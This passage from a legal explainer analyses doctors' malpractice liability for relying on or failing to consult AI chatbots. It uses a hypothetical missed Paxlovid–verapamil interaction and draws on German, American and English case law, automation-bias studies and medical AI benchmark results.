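Section 630a of the German Civil Code requires treatment to meet the generally accepted professional standards of the time, unless doctor and patient have agreed otherwise. The judge usually appoints an independent doctor from the defendant's specialty to explain what those standards required. Both sides can question this expert and submit opinions they have paid for, and the judge must deal with any contradictions before deciding. Professional guidelines do not replace the expert, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that courts must not simply equate them with the standard.

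This reduces the contest between hired witnesses that is common in American and English trials, but gives one expert's view more influence. If the Paxlovid doctor practised in Germany, much would depend on how the court phrased its questions to the expert. If the judge asked only whether doctors may use chatbots, the expert might say yes. It would be more useful to ask whether a competent doctor in that specialty would have prescribed Paxlovid without confirming the chatbot's answer.

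### Proving the standard while practice is changing

All these systems judge the doctor by the standard of care at the time of treatment. A trial may take place years later, when chatbots have improved and doctors' habits have changed, so the expert must describe practice as it was on the day of the prescription. Lawyers should collect the guidelines, policies and product instructions in force on that date before newer versions replace them.

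American patients who sue for malpractice nearly always need an expert witness. Section 6 of the restatement makes exceptions for carelessness that jurors can recognise from common knowledge, for injuries that ordinarily don't happen without negligence, and for providers who admit the breach. Some states require an expert's support from the start. In New Jersey, for example, the patient must file an expert's affidavit that the care fell outside acceptable professional standards. An expert on the Paxlovid prescription needs to know how doctors prescribe, not how a language model works.

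Guidelines from professional bodies can fill gaps, but section 6 lets doctors rely on them more than patients can. A doctor can rebut a patient's claim by showing that they followed a relevant and authoritative guideline, and a jury may find that sufficient, but a patient cannot prove a breach just by showing that the doctor departed from one. Stewart and Peck urge courts to reject this rule. They argue that no court has adopted it, that guidelines often conflict, and that some of their sponsors want to protect doctors from claims. They cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 bodies. Under the federal rules of evidence and similar state rules, a patient's expert can still rely on a guideline as a reliable authority and read from it in court, although the jury does not receive it as an exhibit.

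In the Paxlovid case, the patient would want to rely on guidance for prescribing Paxlovid, which predates any guidance on chatbots. Doctors had to check for drug interactions before they had AI, so showing that the profession had not yet agreed on how to use chatbots would not help the doctor much.

American courts also generally let juries consider hospital policies as evidence, but do not treat them as the standard of care, because a hospital may set rules stricter than ordinary care requires. A ban on unapproved chatbots would show that the employer had recognised the danger and, if the doctor had read it, that the doctor had been warned. A policy that allowed chatbots would help the defence only if it covered the task in question, and a court could still find the policy too lax.

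Evidence of what peers do is the weakest part of the record. The American Medical Association's survey shows that many doctors use AI, but its published figures do not show how many prescribe based on a chatbot's answer without consulting another source. A defence expert who testified that this practice was common would be relying on personal impressions, which the patient's lawyer could point out.

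### When common practice is still negligent

If better surveys showed that most doctors check interactions with a chatbot alone, that would be strong evidence for the defence everywhere and perhaps conclusive in a strict custom state, but it would not show that the practice was safe. Peters gives the example of radical mastectomy, an extensive and disfiguring operation for breast cancer. Cancer doctors were so sure of its benefits that they held up clinical trials for decades, while thousands of women underwent an operation that turned out to be worthless. He also describes how slowly doctors adopt better methods. Fifteen years after a major study had shown the value of strict glucose control in diabetes, only one patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year.

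American courts have occasionally held a whole specialty's custom negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, and the defendants had followed that custom. The Washington Supreme Court found them negligent anyway. The restatement's comments call the decision anomalous, so a patient's lawyer should not build a case on it. In a more moderate footnote in *Klimko v. Rose*, the New Jersey Supreme Court suggested that custom is not conclusive when a risk is obvious and a precaution is available, if reasonable care would call for that precaution. The remark was not necessary to the decision, and New Jersey courts have made little use of it since. But it fits the Paxlovid case much better than *Helling* does, because prescribers know about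 the danger and the precaution was to look up two drug names.

The reasons for a custom affect how far a court should trust it. Judges deferred to doctors because they assumed doctors chose their methods for the patient's benefit. Hospital staff who told Wolters Kluwer they had used unauthorised AI tools most often gave a faster workflow as the reason. Saving time can benefit patients too, but a custom adopted for speed is weaker evidence of safety than one adopted because doctors had tested it.

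The argument also favours doctors who adopt AI early. Under a strict custom rule, a doctor with good evidence for a new method risks liability simply because few others use it. Peters thinks a reasonable-care standard protects such a doctor better. A doctor who had tested a chatbot's clinician edition against a drug reference and opened its citations each time could defend using it even if few others did. Courts may eventually face the separate question of whether a doctor was negligent for not using AI.

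### The framework of Price, Gerke and Cohen

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen published a framework in the medical journal *JAMA* for predicting when American doctors who use AI will be liable. It sorts cases by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it, which gives eight combinations. In the table, a doctor who rejects a recommendation for standard care gives nonstandard care, and vice versa. "Harm" means that the patient does worse than they would have with the other kind of care.

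| AI recommends | Recommendation is | Doctor | Result for patient | Predicted liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Harm | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Harm | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Follows | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects | Harm | No |
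| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows | Harm | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Good | No |

Price, Gerke and Cohen predicted that a doctor would be liable only if the care was non-standard and the patient was harmed, whatever the AI advised. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that they therefore concluded the safest use of medical AI for doctors is as a "confirmatory tool" that supports decisions they would make anyway. They also pointed out that fear of liability gives doctors a reason to refuse AI recommendations that are better than standard care, so patients may lose the benefit.

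The Paxlovid case belongs in the seventh row. By reporting no interaction, the chatbot in effect recommended prescribing Paxlovid and leaving the verapamil unchanged. That advice was wrong and departed from standard care, and the doctor followed it, so the framework predicts liability.

However, the table is designed for doctors who know what standard care is and can choose to depart from it. The Paxlovid doctor was using the chatbot to find out what standard care required, and did not intend to try anything unusual. The defence could argue that the law requires a doctor to check in a reasonable way, not to get the right answer, so the court should judge how the doctor checked. This is a fair criticism of the table, which has no column for how carefully the doctor examined the advice. But the argument helps the defence only if asking a consumer chatbot, and nothing else, was a reasonable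 way to check.

The prediction also depends on what counts as standard care, and the framework anticipated that this would change. If following a particular AI system became accepted practice for a task, a doctor who followed its unusual advice could claim to have given standard care. According to Medical Economics (2025), Gerke still described confirmatory use as the safest course "for now" in October 2025. She also suggested, based on research on potential jurors, that AI use might be closer to the standard of care than people think. Any such change is likely to come task by task, and sooner for tools that regulators or specialist societies have endorsed than for a consumer chatbot.

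To use the chatbot for confirmation, the Paxlovid doctor would have had to look up the interaction first and then ask the chatbot. The doctor would then have seen the two answers conflict before signing the prescription.

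## Judge whether relying on the chatbot's answer was careless

Lawyers often tell doctors to use chatbots to augment their professional judgment, not replace it. Mello and Guha (2023) write in *ChatGPT and Physicians' Malpractice Risk* that doctors could understandably find this advice unhelpful. No competent doctor follows software blindly, and the advice does not explain how to augment judgment in practice. Anyone reviewing the Paxlovid prescription needs more specific questions.

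Court decisions are only a rough starting point. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examined 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. In one, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), heart-screening software had classed a young man with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. According to the Alabama opinion on FindLaw, the company's witness testified that no independent doctor reviewed the results before the report went back to the clinic. The court allowed a trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the result or reached the right conclusion themselves.

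A New Jersey case is closer to the Paxlovid prescription. The New Jersey Courts (2018) opinion describes a doctor who followed a weight-loss software program and prescribed the drug Cytomel to Michelle Skounakis. Her husband blamed her death on a drug combination the program had allegedly endorsed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) reports that the appeal court revived his claims against the doctor and the software company because the trial judge had wrongly excluded his expert. Neither ruling decided that a doctor was careless, and neither program was a chatbot, but following the software did not end either claim.

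### Six questions for a reviewer

The first step is to establish what the doctor used the chatbot for, because the standard of care depends on the task. A doctor who asks for clearer wording in a letter has already made the medical decision, but one who asks about a drug interaction may be about to base a decision on the answer.

The next question is how bad an error would be. A missed drug interaction can put the patient in hospital, while a clumsy sentence in a letter is a nuisance. Mello and Guha include severity among four factors for rating the legal risk of an AI tool, along with how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm, and how likely the injury is to attract compensation. They designed the list for healthcare organisations. The last factor matters to a hospital's budget but has no bearing on whether the doctor was careful.

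The reviewer should then ask whether the doctor had time to check the answer and, if so, whether the doctor checked it against a source that is independent of the chatbot and covers the exact point. For a drug interaction, that source could be the drug's official label or an interaction database. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check, and asking a second chatbot is little better, since it may have learned from the same texts.

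The doctor's knowledge of the tool's limits also matters. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that professional negligence may include failing to understand the technology's limitations or to ensure that the system has been tested enough for the task. Legal Futures quotes the taskforce's view that a professional who does not oversee an AI system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". Clyde & Co add that a poor understanding of the tool would support an argument that the professional could not have used reasonable care.

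A single doctor cannot test a commercial chatbot scientifically, so a doctor's duty must be more modest, such as trying the chatbot on questions with known answers or reading published tests. A doctor who had read the study of ChatGPT's drug answers would have known that ChatGPT had got this question wrong.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a surgeons' society, calls the clinical output of general commercial systems "unreliable and potentially dangerous" because no regulator has evaluated them as decision support. A tool can be accurate without a regulator's evaluation, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the output is unreliable or dangerous, but it does mean that the doctor needs some other reason to trust the answer.

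Finally, relying on the answer may have been careless if it did not fit the patient. A chatbot on a personal account has only the facts that the doctor types in, and an answer that is right for most patients may be wrong for one who is pregnant or has kidney disease. A commentator in The Hospitalist thought that a plaintiff could have a very strong argument if the doctor relied on a software prompt to the exclusion of other information about the patient. But Mello and Guha found that because algorithms perform differently for different groups, patients struggle to show that a doctor should have known the output was unreliable for them. The Paxlovid patient does not have this problem, because the doctor asked about verapamil by name.

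### Four tasks compared

| Task | Serious error to look for | Suitable check | What would probably be careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug lookup | Missed interaction or wrong dose | Drug label or interaction database | Prescribing on the answer alone |
| List of possible diagnoses | A dangerous condition missing from the list | The doctor's own list, made first, then examination and tests | Treating the list as complete |
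| Drafted discharge note | Wrong dose, invented history or missing follow-up | Line-by-line comparison with the chart | Signing it unread |
| Urgent decision | Wrong treatment with no time to correct it | Emergency protocol, or a colleague or pharmacist on hand | Using the chatbot when a better source is just as quick |

A drug lookup is the easiest of these to check, because the right answer is usually in print. A chatbot's list of possible diagnoses is harder to check, because no reference work contains the right list for a particular patient and the doctor has to reason through the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that users defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor who uses the list to add to their own ideas is in a much better position than one who uses it to rule conditions out.

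Discharge notes can be checked against the chart, but checking takes time. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions were probably the hardest errors to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors and found that AI-drafted replies often created more editing work than they saved. A doctor who uses drafts to save time therefore has a motive to skim them.

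The law holds a doctor making an urgent decision only to what a reasonable doctor could do in the time available. The FDA thinks urgency makes automation bias worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests the effect depends on the task. Either way, urgency does not excuse a poor choice of source. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest has a printed protocol and a team in the room, and would have to explain why they used a chatbot instead.

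### What a check is worth

Judge Learned Hand, who refused in 1932 to let an industry's custom settle what was careful, later proposed a way of weighing precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, he wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Since a check catches only some errors, the formula needs another factor here, c, for the share of harmful errors that the check would catch:

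B < c × P × L

Suppose that one chatbot answer in 1,000 causes a $50,000 injury if nobody checks it. The expected harm is $50 per answer (1/1,000 × $50,000). A check that takes two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $5. The check is worth making if it catches more than a tenth of the harmful errors, because it then prevents more than $5 of expected harm.

The rate of one injury per 1,000 answers is hypothetical but not far-fetched. OpenAI's physician advisers rated all but four in 1,000 of its clinician edition's answers safe and accurate. If one of those four injured a patient, the rate would be one in 1,000.

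The formula can also be used to compare two checks. Suppose rereading the answer costs $2 and catches a quarter of harmful errors, while looking the drugs up in a database costs $5 and catches nine-tenths. Rereading prevents $12.50 of expected harm, and the lookup prevents $45. Rereading was worth its cost, but a doctor who did only that was still careless by this measure, because the lookup would have prevented another $32.50 of expected harm for $3 more.

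Whether a check is worth making depends on the task. If one drafted referral letter in 100,000 would cause a $50,000 injury, the expected harm is 50 cents per letter, so a separate $5 check is not worth making even if it catches every error. For a patient already taking a drug with many interactions, the risk might be one in 200. The expected harm is then $250, and the same check is worth making if it catches more than one in 50 harmful errors.

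Nobody knows the true values of P and c, and both can change when the developer replaces the model. An average rate also leaves out what the doctor knew about the particular patient. Besides taking time, checking can delay treatment or raise a false alarm that leads the doctor to abandon a correct answer. The formula also adds up dollars regardless of who pays them. The doctor saves the $5, while the patient suffers the injury, which may include pain or death that is hard to value in dollars.

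Courts do not decide malpractice cases by cost-benefit calculation. American jurors seldom see the numbers it would require, and an English judge applying *Bolitho* doesn't expect experts to quantify the risks and benefits they weigh. If competent doctors always make a certain check, a doctor who skips it can be liable even if the check fails a cost-benefit test. The calculation is most useful for explaining why it is hard to justify skipping a precaution that takes a minute.

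### Trials in which clinicians received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so they should have been hard to mislead. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive the original recommendations and half to receive a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

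Three physicians who did not know which version each doctor had received then scored the reasoning. Doctors given the original recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given the flawed version averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the flawed version.

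These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong answer. They include three cases in which both groups had sound advice, and only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial was small, and all its participants had taken the course. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

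Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Real products make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's care depended on the readings, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts but does not measure how often it does so in practice.

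The chatbot's Paxlovid answer was an error of omission because it failed to report a danger. A study of ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service tested the effect of similar errors. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The researchers deliberately included many such errors among the 60 examinations, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

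Doctors also miss errors in text they are supposed to edit. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it adequately, yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

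Citations do not reliably keep doctors from accepting a chatbot's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose overall. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, which was its own error rather than a planted one. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support. Still, a doctor who opens a citation has to read it with some suspicion.

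Explanations have not worked much better. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

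### Whether human review is enough

Many policies and product terms make human review the main safeguard. The trials suggest that review is weak protection if it means reading the answer and deciding whether it sounds right.

A better rule would say which source to check and when. A doctor can follow an instruction to look up every interaction in the hospital's drug database before prescribing, and a reviewer can later check whether they did. An instruction to "exercise clinical judgment" is harder to follow and to check. Sánchez also favours having clinicians form a view before consulting the system and verify any disagreement, but presents this as part of an untested framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to think that such changes could help, since how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is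 accountable.

Even good review misses some errors. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists working with a model found more drug problems than the pharmacists or the model did alone, but they still detected only two-thirds of those that could cause serious harm. Telling clinicians simply to distrust AI also has a drawback. Medical Economics reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject found that people override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

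In court, both sides could use the trials. The defence could say that AI advice misleads even trained doctors, so being misled does not show carelessness. It could add that, in one experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. The patient could reply that the danger was well known, which is why a careful doctor consults a separate source. The patient's argument seems better, at least when the doctor had time to look up the answer, because evidence that many doctors would have believed it does not show that responsible doctors would have prescribed on it without checking.

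### What to record

If a chatbot's answer affects a decision about a patient, the doctor should record the question, the answer, how they checked it, and why they accepted or rejected it. Noting the tool's name and the date also helps, since the model may soon change. Sokol, whose September 2026 article Sánchez cites, recommends that clinicians be able to justify their decision by some reason other than that the system advised it. Sokol also reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI use is a possible factor, so these notes may soon matter in litigation.

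An adequate note for the Paxlovid patient could be two sentences long. The doctor might first write that ChatGPT answered no when asked whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, but that the drug label warned of an interaction. The doctor would then record the treatment chosen and the reason. A doctor who uses a chatbot to fix the grammar of a letter doesn't need such a note, and requiring one would probably lead staff to record nothing.

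A note made at the time helps a careful doctor because a trial may come years later, when nobody remembers the consultation. The note can show that the doctor considered the particular patient, or had a sound reason to reject advice that later turned out to be right.

The same note can hurt a careless doctor. If it records the question and the answer but no check, the patient's lawyer has a written account of the breach. A note that the doctor saw a warning and prescribed anyway is worse, unless it gives a good reason. A stock phrase such as "AI output reviewed and verified" is also risky, and will not persuade anyone if the audit log shows that the doctor signed the prescription four seconds after the answer appeared.

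None of this is a good reason to leave the chatbot out of the notes. The other side may recover the conversation from the account or the device, and the gap in the notes could then look like concealment. Recording a check that never happened, or changing the entry after the patient complains, can damage the doctor's credibility more than the original mistake.

### What to tell the patient

Doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a proposed treatment and the reasonable alternatives. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. Many US states apply a similar patient-centred test, while others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

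These rules concern the treatment more than the doctor's research. A doctor does not normally have to tell a patient which textbook they consulted, and a chatbot used to look up a fact seems no different. The case for disclosure is stronger when AI has a larger role, for example when it plans an operation or when the doctor intends to follow a recommendation they cannot verify. Some statutes also require disclosure in particular settings, regardless of the common law.

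Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that a surgeon's ethical discussion with a patient should likely cover what the AI does, how it might fail, what safeguards exist and what care without it would involve. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce comes somewhat closer to describing a legal duty, because it lists a lack of transparency with clients about AI among the possible grounds of negligence. But its list covers professionals in general, and a solicitor's client paying for personal advice may have different expectations from a patient who wants the right drug.

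Telling the patient about ChatGPT would not have protected the Paxlovid doctor from liability. The law firm Cripps writes in *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* that telling a client about the AI does not excuse carelessness in choosing or supervising it. The patient needed to know about the drug interaction and the alternatives. A consent claim based only on the doctor's silence about ChatGPT would be weak. The patient would normally have to show that knowing about the chatbot would have changed their decision, and many patients would just have asked the doctor to double-check.

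### Asking patients about their own chatbots

Etkin and Joralemon argue that doctors may also come to have a duty to ask whether patients have taken advice from a chatbot. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or around 7 per cent of everyone surveyed, had changed their medications because of it.

Part of this duty already exists, because US hospital accreditation standards require clinicians to ask what a patient is taking, including supplements and herbal remedies. They should therefore find out about a pill the patient took on a chatbot's advice. The usual questions may not reveal a drug the patient has stopped, one they are thinking of starting, or a diagnosis they have settled on. Etkin and Joralemon would add a question to the intake form asking whether the patient has used an AI chatbot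 for advice about medications or symptoms. Patients seldom volunteer such things. Research on herbal and similar remedies suggests that patients tell their doctors about them only about a third of the time, often because nobody asks.

This is a prediction about where malpractice law may go, and Etkin and Joralemon cite no court that has imposed the duty. Under the ordinary test, an expert would have to say that a reasonably prudent doctor in the same specialty would have asked about AI use, and few could say that yet. Asking directly whether the patient has stopped or changed any medicine would also reveal much of the danger without mentioning AI. Asking about AI still takes little effort, though the doctor then has to deal with the answer. If the Paxlovid patient had reported that a chatbot told them to take extra verapamil for a headache, a careful doctor could not have ignored it.

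### The Paxlovid prescription with and without a check

On the original facts, the doctor was probably careless. A wrong answer could cause serious injury, there was time to check it, and the doctor relied only on a consumer chatbot. The defence can point out that chatbots are usually right and that the clinic was busy, but neither is a good reason to skip a one-minute lookup. An American jury could readily find a breach, and the defence would probably fail under *Bolam* and *Bolitho* too.

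An interaction database should have shown the danger if the doctor had looked up both drugs. A doctor who then chose another antiviral, or adjusted the verapamil and monitored the patient, would have given reasonable care, even if they had asked the chatbot first. A doctor who saw the warning but believed the chatbot instead would be in a worse position than one who had checked nothing, because they would have had actual notice of the risk.

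The case is harder if the doctor relied on a database that wrongly reported no interaction. The profession relies on such databases, so the doctor could argue strongly that using one was reasonable. The patient's expert could still testify that any prescriber should have recognised the danger without looking it up. A court might accept that, but the patient would have a much weaker claim against the doctor and might do better to sue the database's supplier.

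## Judge whether failing to consult a chatbot was careless

A patient can also accuse a doctor of failing to consult a chatbot that would have given the right answer. Suppose the Paxlovid doctor prescribed without checking a drug label, a database or an AI tool, and a current model would have warned about the verapamil. The patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor was careless not to use a better tool that was free and took seconds. In the United States, this argument draws on two old cases, one about tugboats and one about an eye test.

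### The tugboats without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A radio forecast earlier that evening had predicted strong winds, and several other tows had already taken shelter after a previous forecast. The two tugs missed the evening forecast because the only radios on board belonged to the crews and were not working. A gale blew up the next day, and two barges sank off New Jersey with their cargoes. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reprints the 1932 appeal opinion, in which Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable.

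Hand's best-known remark is that some precautions are so important that even their "universal disregard" does not excuse omitting them. But he did not need that principle to decide the case. He found no custom for the owner to rely on, because one towing line equipped its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. He also found that an adequate radio cost little and worked reasonably well if maintained.

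Doctors' use of chatbots in 2026 resembles the tugboats' use of radios in The T.J. Hooper in some ways. Some hospitals supply chatbots, and elsewhere staff use their own accounts. But a chatbot composes its own answer and may get it wrong, while a working radio only relayed the weather service's forecast. Hand was also judging a shipping business, and many states give more weight to custom when the defendant is a doctor.

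### The glaucoma test

In *Helling v. Carey* (Washington Supreme Court, 1974), the patient first saw her eye doctors in 1959 and returned many times between 1963 and 1968 with trouble that they blamed on her contact lenses. When one of them finally measured her eye pressure, he found glaucoma, which he thought she had probably had for at least ten years. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests at her age.

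The court nevertheless ruled that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, and sent the case back for a trial on damages only. It stressed that the test was simple, fairly cheap and harmless, required no judgment, and would certainly have detected the disease. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He preferred to describe the ruling as close to strict liability, or liability without fault.

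Doctors asked the state legislature to reverse *Helling*, and it passed a new statute in 1975. The Washington Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the statute had not overturned *Helling*. The original bill had required the skill and care that other practitioners "practiced", but legislators changed the word to "possessed", and doctors can possess a skill they do not routinely use. Even so, the court called *Helling* "unusual" and its rule "limited". It applied the rule to a patient whose severe short-sightedness and borderline pressure readings had given her doctor a specific reason to test further.

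In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court made reasonable prudence the general standard for the state's health professionals and treated actual practice as only some evidence of it. The court still required expert testimony on what was prudent, except in unusual cases such as *Helling*. The patient in *Harris* lost because her lawyers had worded their proposed jury instruction badly.

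Other states have not followed *Helling*, according to the law firm Brandon J. Broderick. Open Casebook's *Professional Negligence* includes a California decision that reached the opposite result, *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank* (1992). The patient's experts criticised how the blood bank screened donors and tested blood in the early years of AIDS. But the evidence showed that it did at least as much as any other blood bank in the country, and the court held that nobody could find it negligent.

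Even where *Helling* applies, consulting a chatbot is not much like the pressure test. The chatbot's answer is not conclusive, and consulting it can cause harm, since wrong advice made doctors less accurate in the trials with planted errors. Looking up two drugs in an interaction database is much more like the pressure test.

### The taskforce's radiologist

English law has no equivalent of *Helling*, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has accepted that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the example in paragraph 67 of the taskforce's Legal Statement, in which a radiologist does not use an AI tool for finding cancerous tumours, although the tool is "extremely effective" and available at a reasonable cost. The taskforce's other examples are an auditor who does not use AI to check for fraud when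 there are more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who does not suggest an AI tool to a client with a large volume of documents.

The taskforce writes that whether and how to use an AI tool "is no different" from the same question about any other tool (quoted in Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). Professionals must keep up as tools improve, but they may decline a tool for good reason. Mandagere notes that a court will often have to ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

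Clyde & Co read the radiologist example together with *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. On that reading, a radiologist could defend not using the system only if responsible colleagues had a logical reason not to use it either. Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English judges have already examined doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology under *Bolitho*, in cases where even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient.

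The example assumes that the system works extremely well and is affordable, which is most of what a patient would have to prove. It also concerns a specialised system with one task, which can be tested on scans with known results. A general-purpose chatbot is used for thousands of tasks, and its performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on another.

### How accurate current models are

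OpenAI published a test, HealthBench Professional, when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a paper on a separate set of medical AI tests, HealthBench Professional contains 525 cases. Each is a conversation between a clinician and a chatbot that stops where the chatbot should reply. The test-taker writes the reply, which earns points under criteria that physicians wrote for that case. The scoring adjusts for the reply's length, because length can affect automated marking.

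OpenAI also had doctors write replies. They worked in the relevant specialty, could search the web and had unlimited time, according to the test summary on Wizwand, a website about AI benchmarks. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's, gives the scores.

| Who wrote the reply | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
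| GPT-5.4 on its own | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors without AI | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Newer models do better. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, a public leaderboard, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 66.0.

A score of 59 does not mean that 59 per cent of the answers were right. OpenAI picked hard cases, including about 3.5 times the usual share of cases that its recent models handled poorly. In about a third of the cases, the doctor was trying to make the model fail.

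The scores also depend heavily on the product. ChatGPT for Clinicians beat the doctors by 15.3 points, but GPT-5.4 on its own beat them by only 4.4. Most of the lead therefore came from what OpenAI had added for clinicians, such as medical source search. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the doctors, and Grok 4.2 did worse. A patient's lawyer who says that "AI outperforms doctors" would have to specify which tool.

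OpenAI wrote the test and ran its own models on it, which is a conflict of interest. The company responds that its models also lead in outside evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM, and it has published the test for others to use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also chose cases that its own models found hard, which should have lowered their scores. The chat format is a bigger problem for the comparison with doctors. When OpenAI released an earlier version, HealthBench, in 2025, it acknowledged that doctors do not usually answer medical questions this way, as The Decoder reported. The same objection applies to the new test.

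OpenAI's review of 6,924 conversations is closer to practice than the benchmark, because physician advisers held the conversations during their daily work. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* says the conversations covered clinical care, documentation and research. Their 99.6 per cent rating for safety and accuracy is far above the benchmark score of 59 points, partly because everyday questions are easier than ones chosen for difficulty. But the review had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done worse without the tool. The published figures also do not show patient outcomes.

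The most useful comparison for deciding whether doctors must consult a chatbot is between clinicians with AI and the same clinicians without it. Berz describes a Max Planck study of over 40,000 diagnoses on about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 per cent of the doctors, and groups that combined people and AI did best, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. That supports asking AI for a second opinion, although the results come from groups rather than from one doctor with one chatbot. The Paxlovid case is closer to the medication study described earlier, in which pharmacists and a model together found more drug problems than either did alone.

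Older studies were less favourable to AI, and defence experts may still cite them. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o averaged 52.1 per cent accuracy. Expert physicians scored 15.8 per cent higher, and less experienced doctors scored about the same as the models. The paper also cites a commentary on six studies, which concluded that help from a language model had not made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. Those results are now out of date. On the 2025 HealthBench, doctors could still improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the unedited answers of OpenAI's newest models were outscoring those of doctors.

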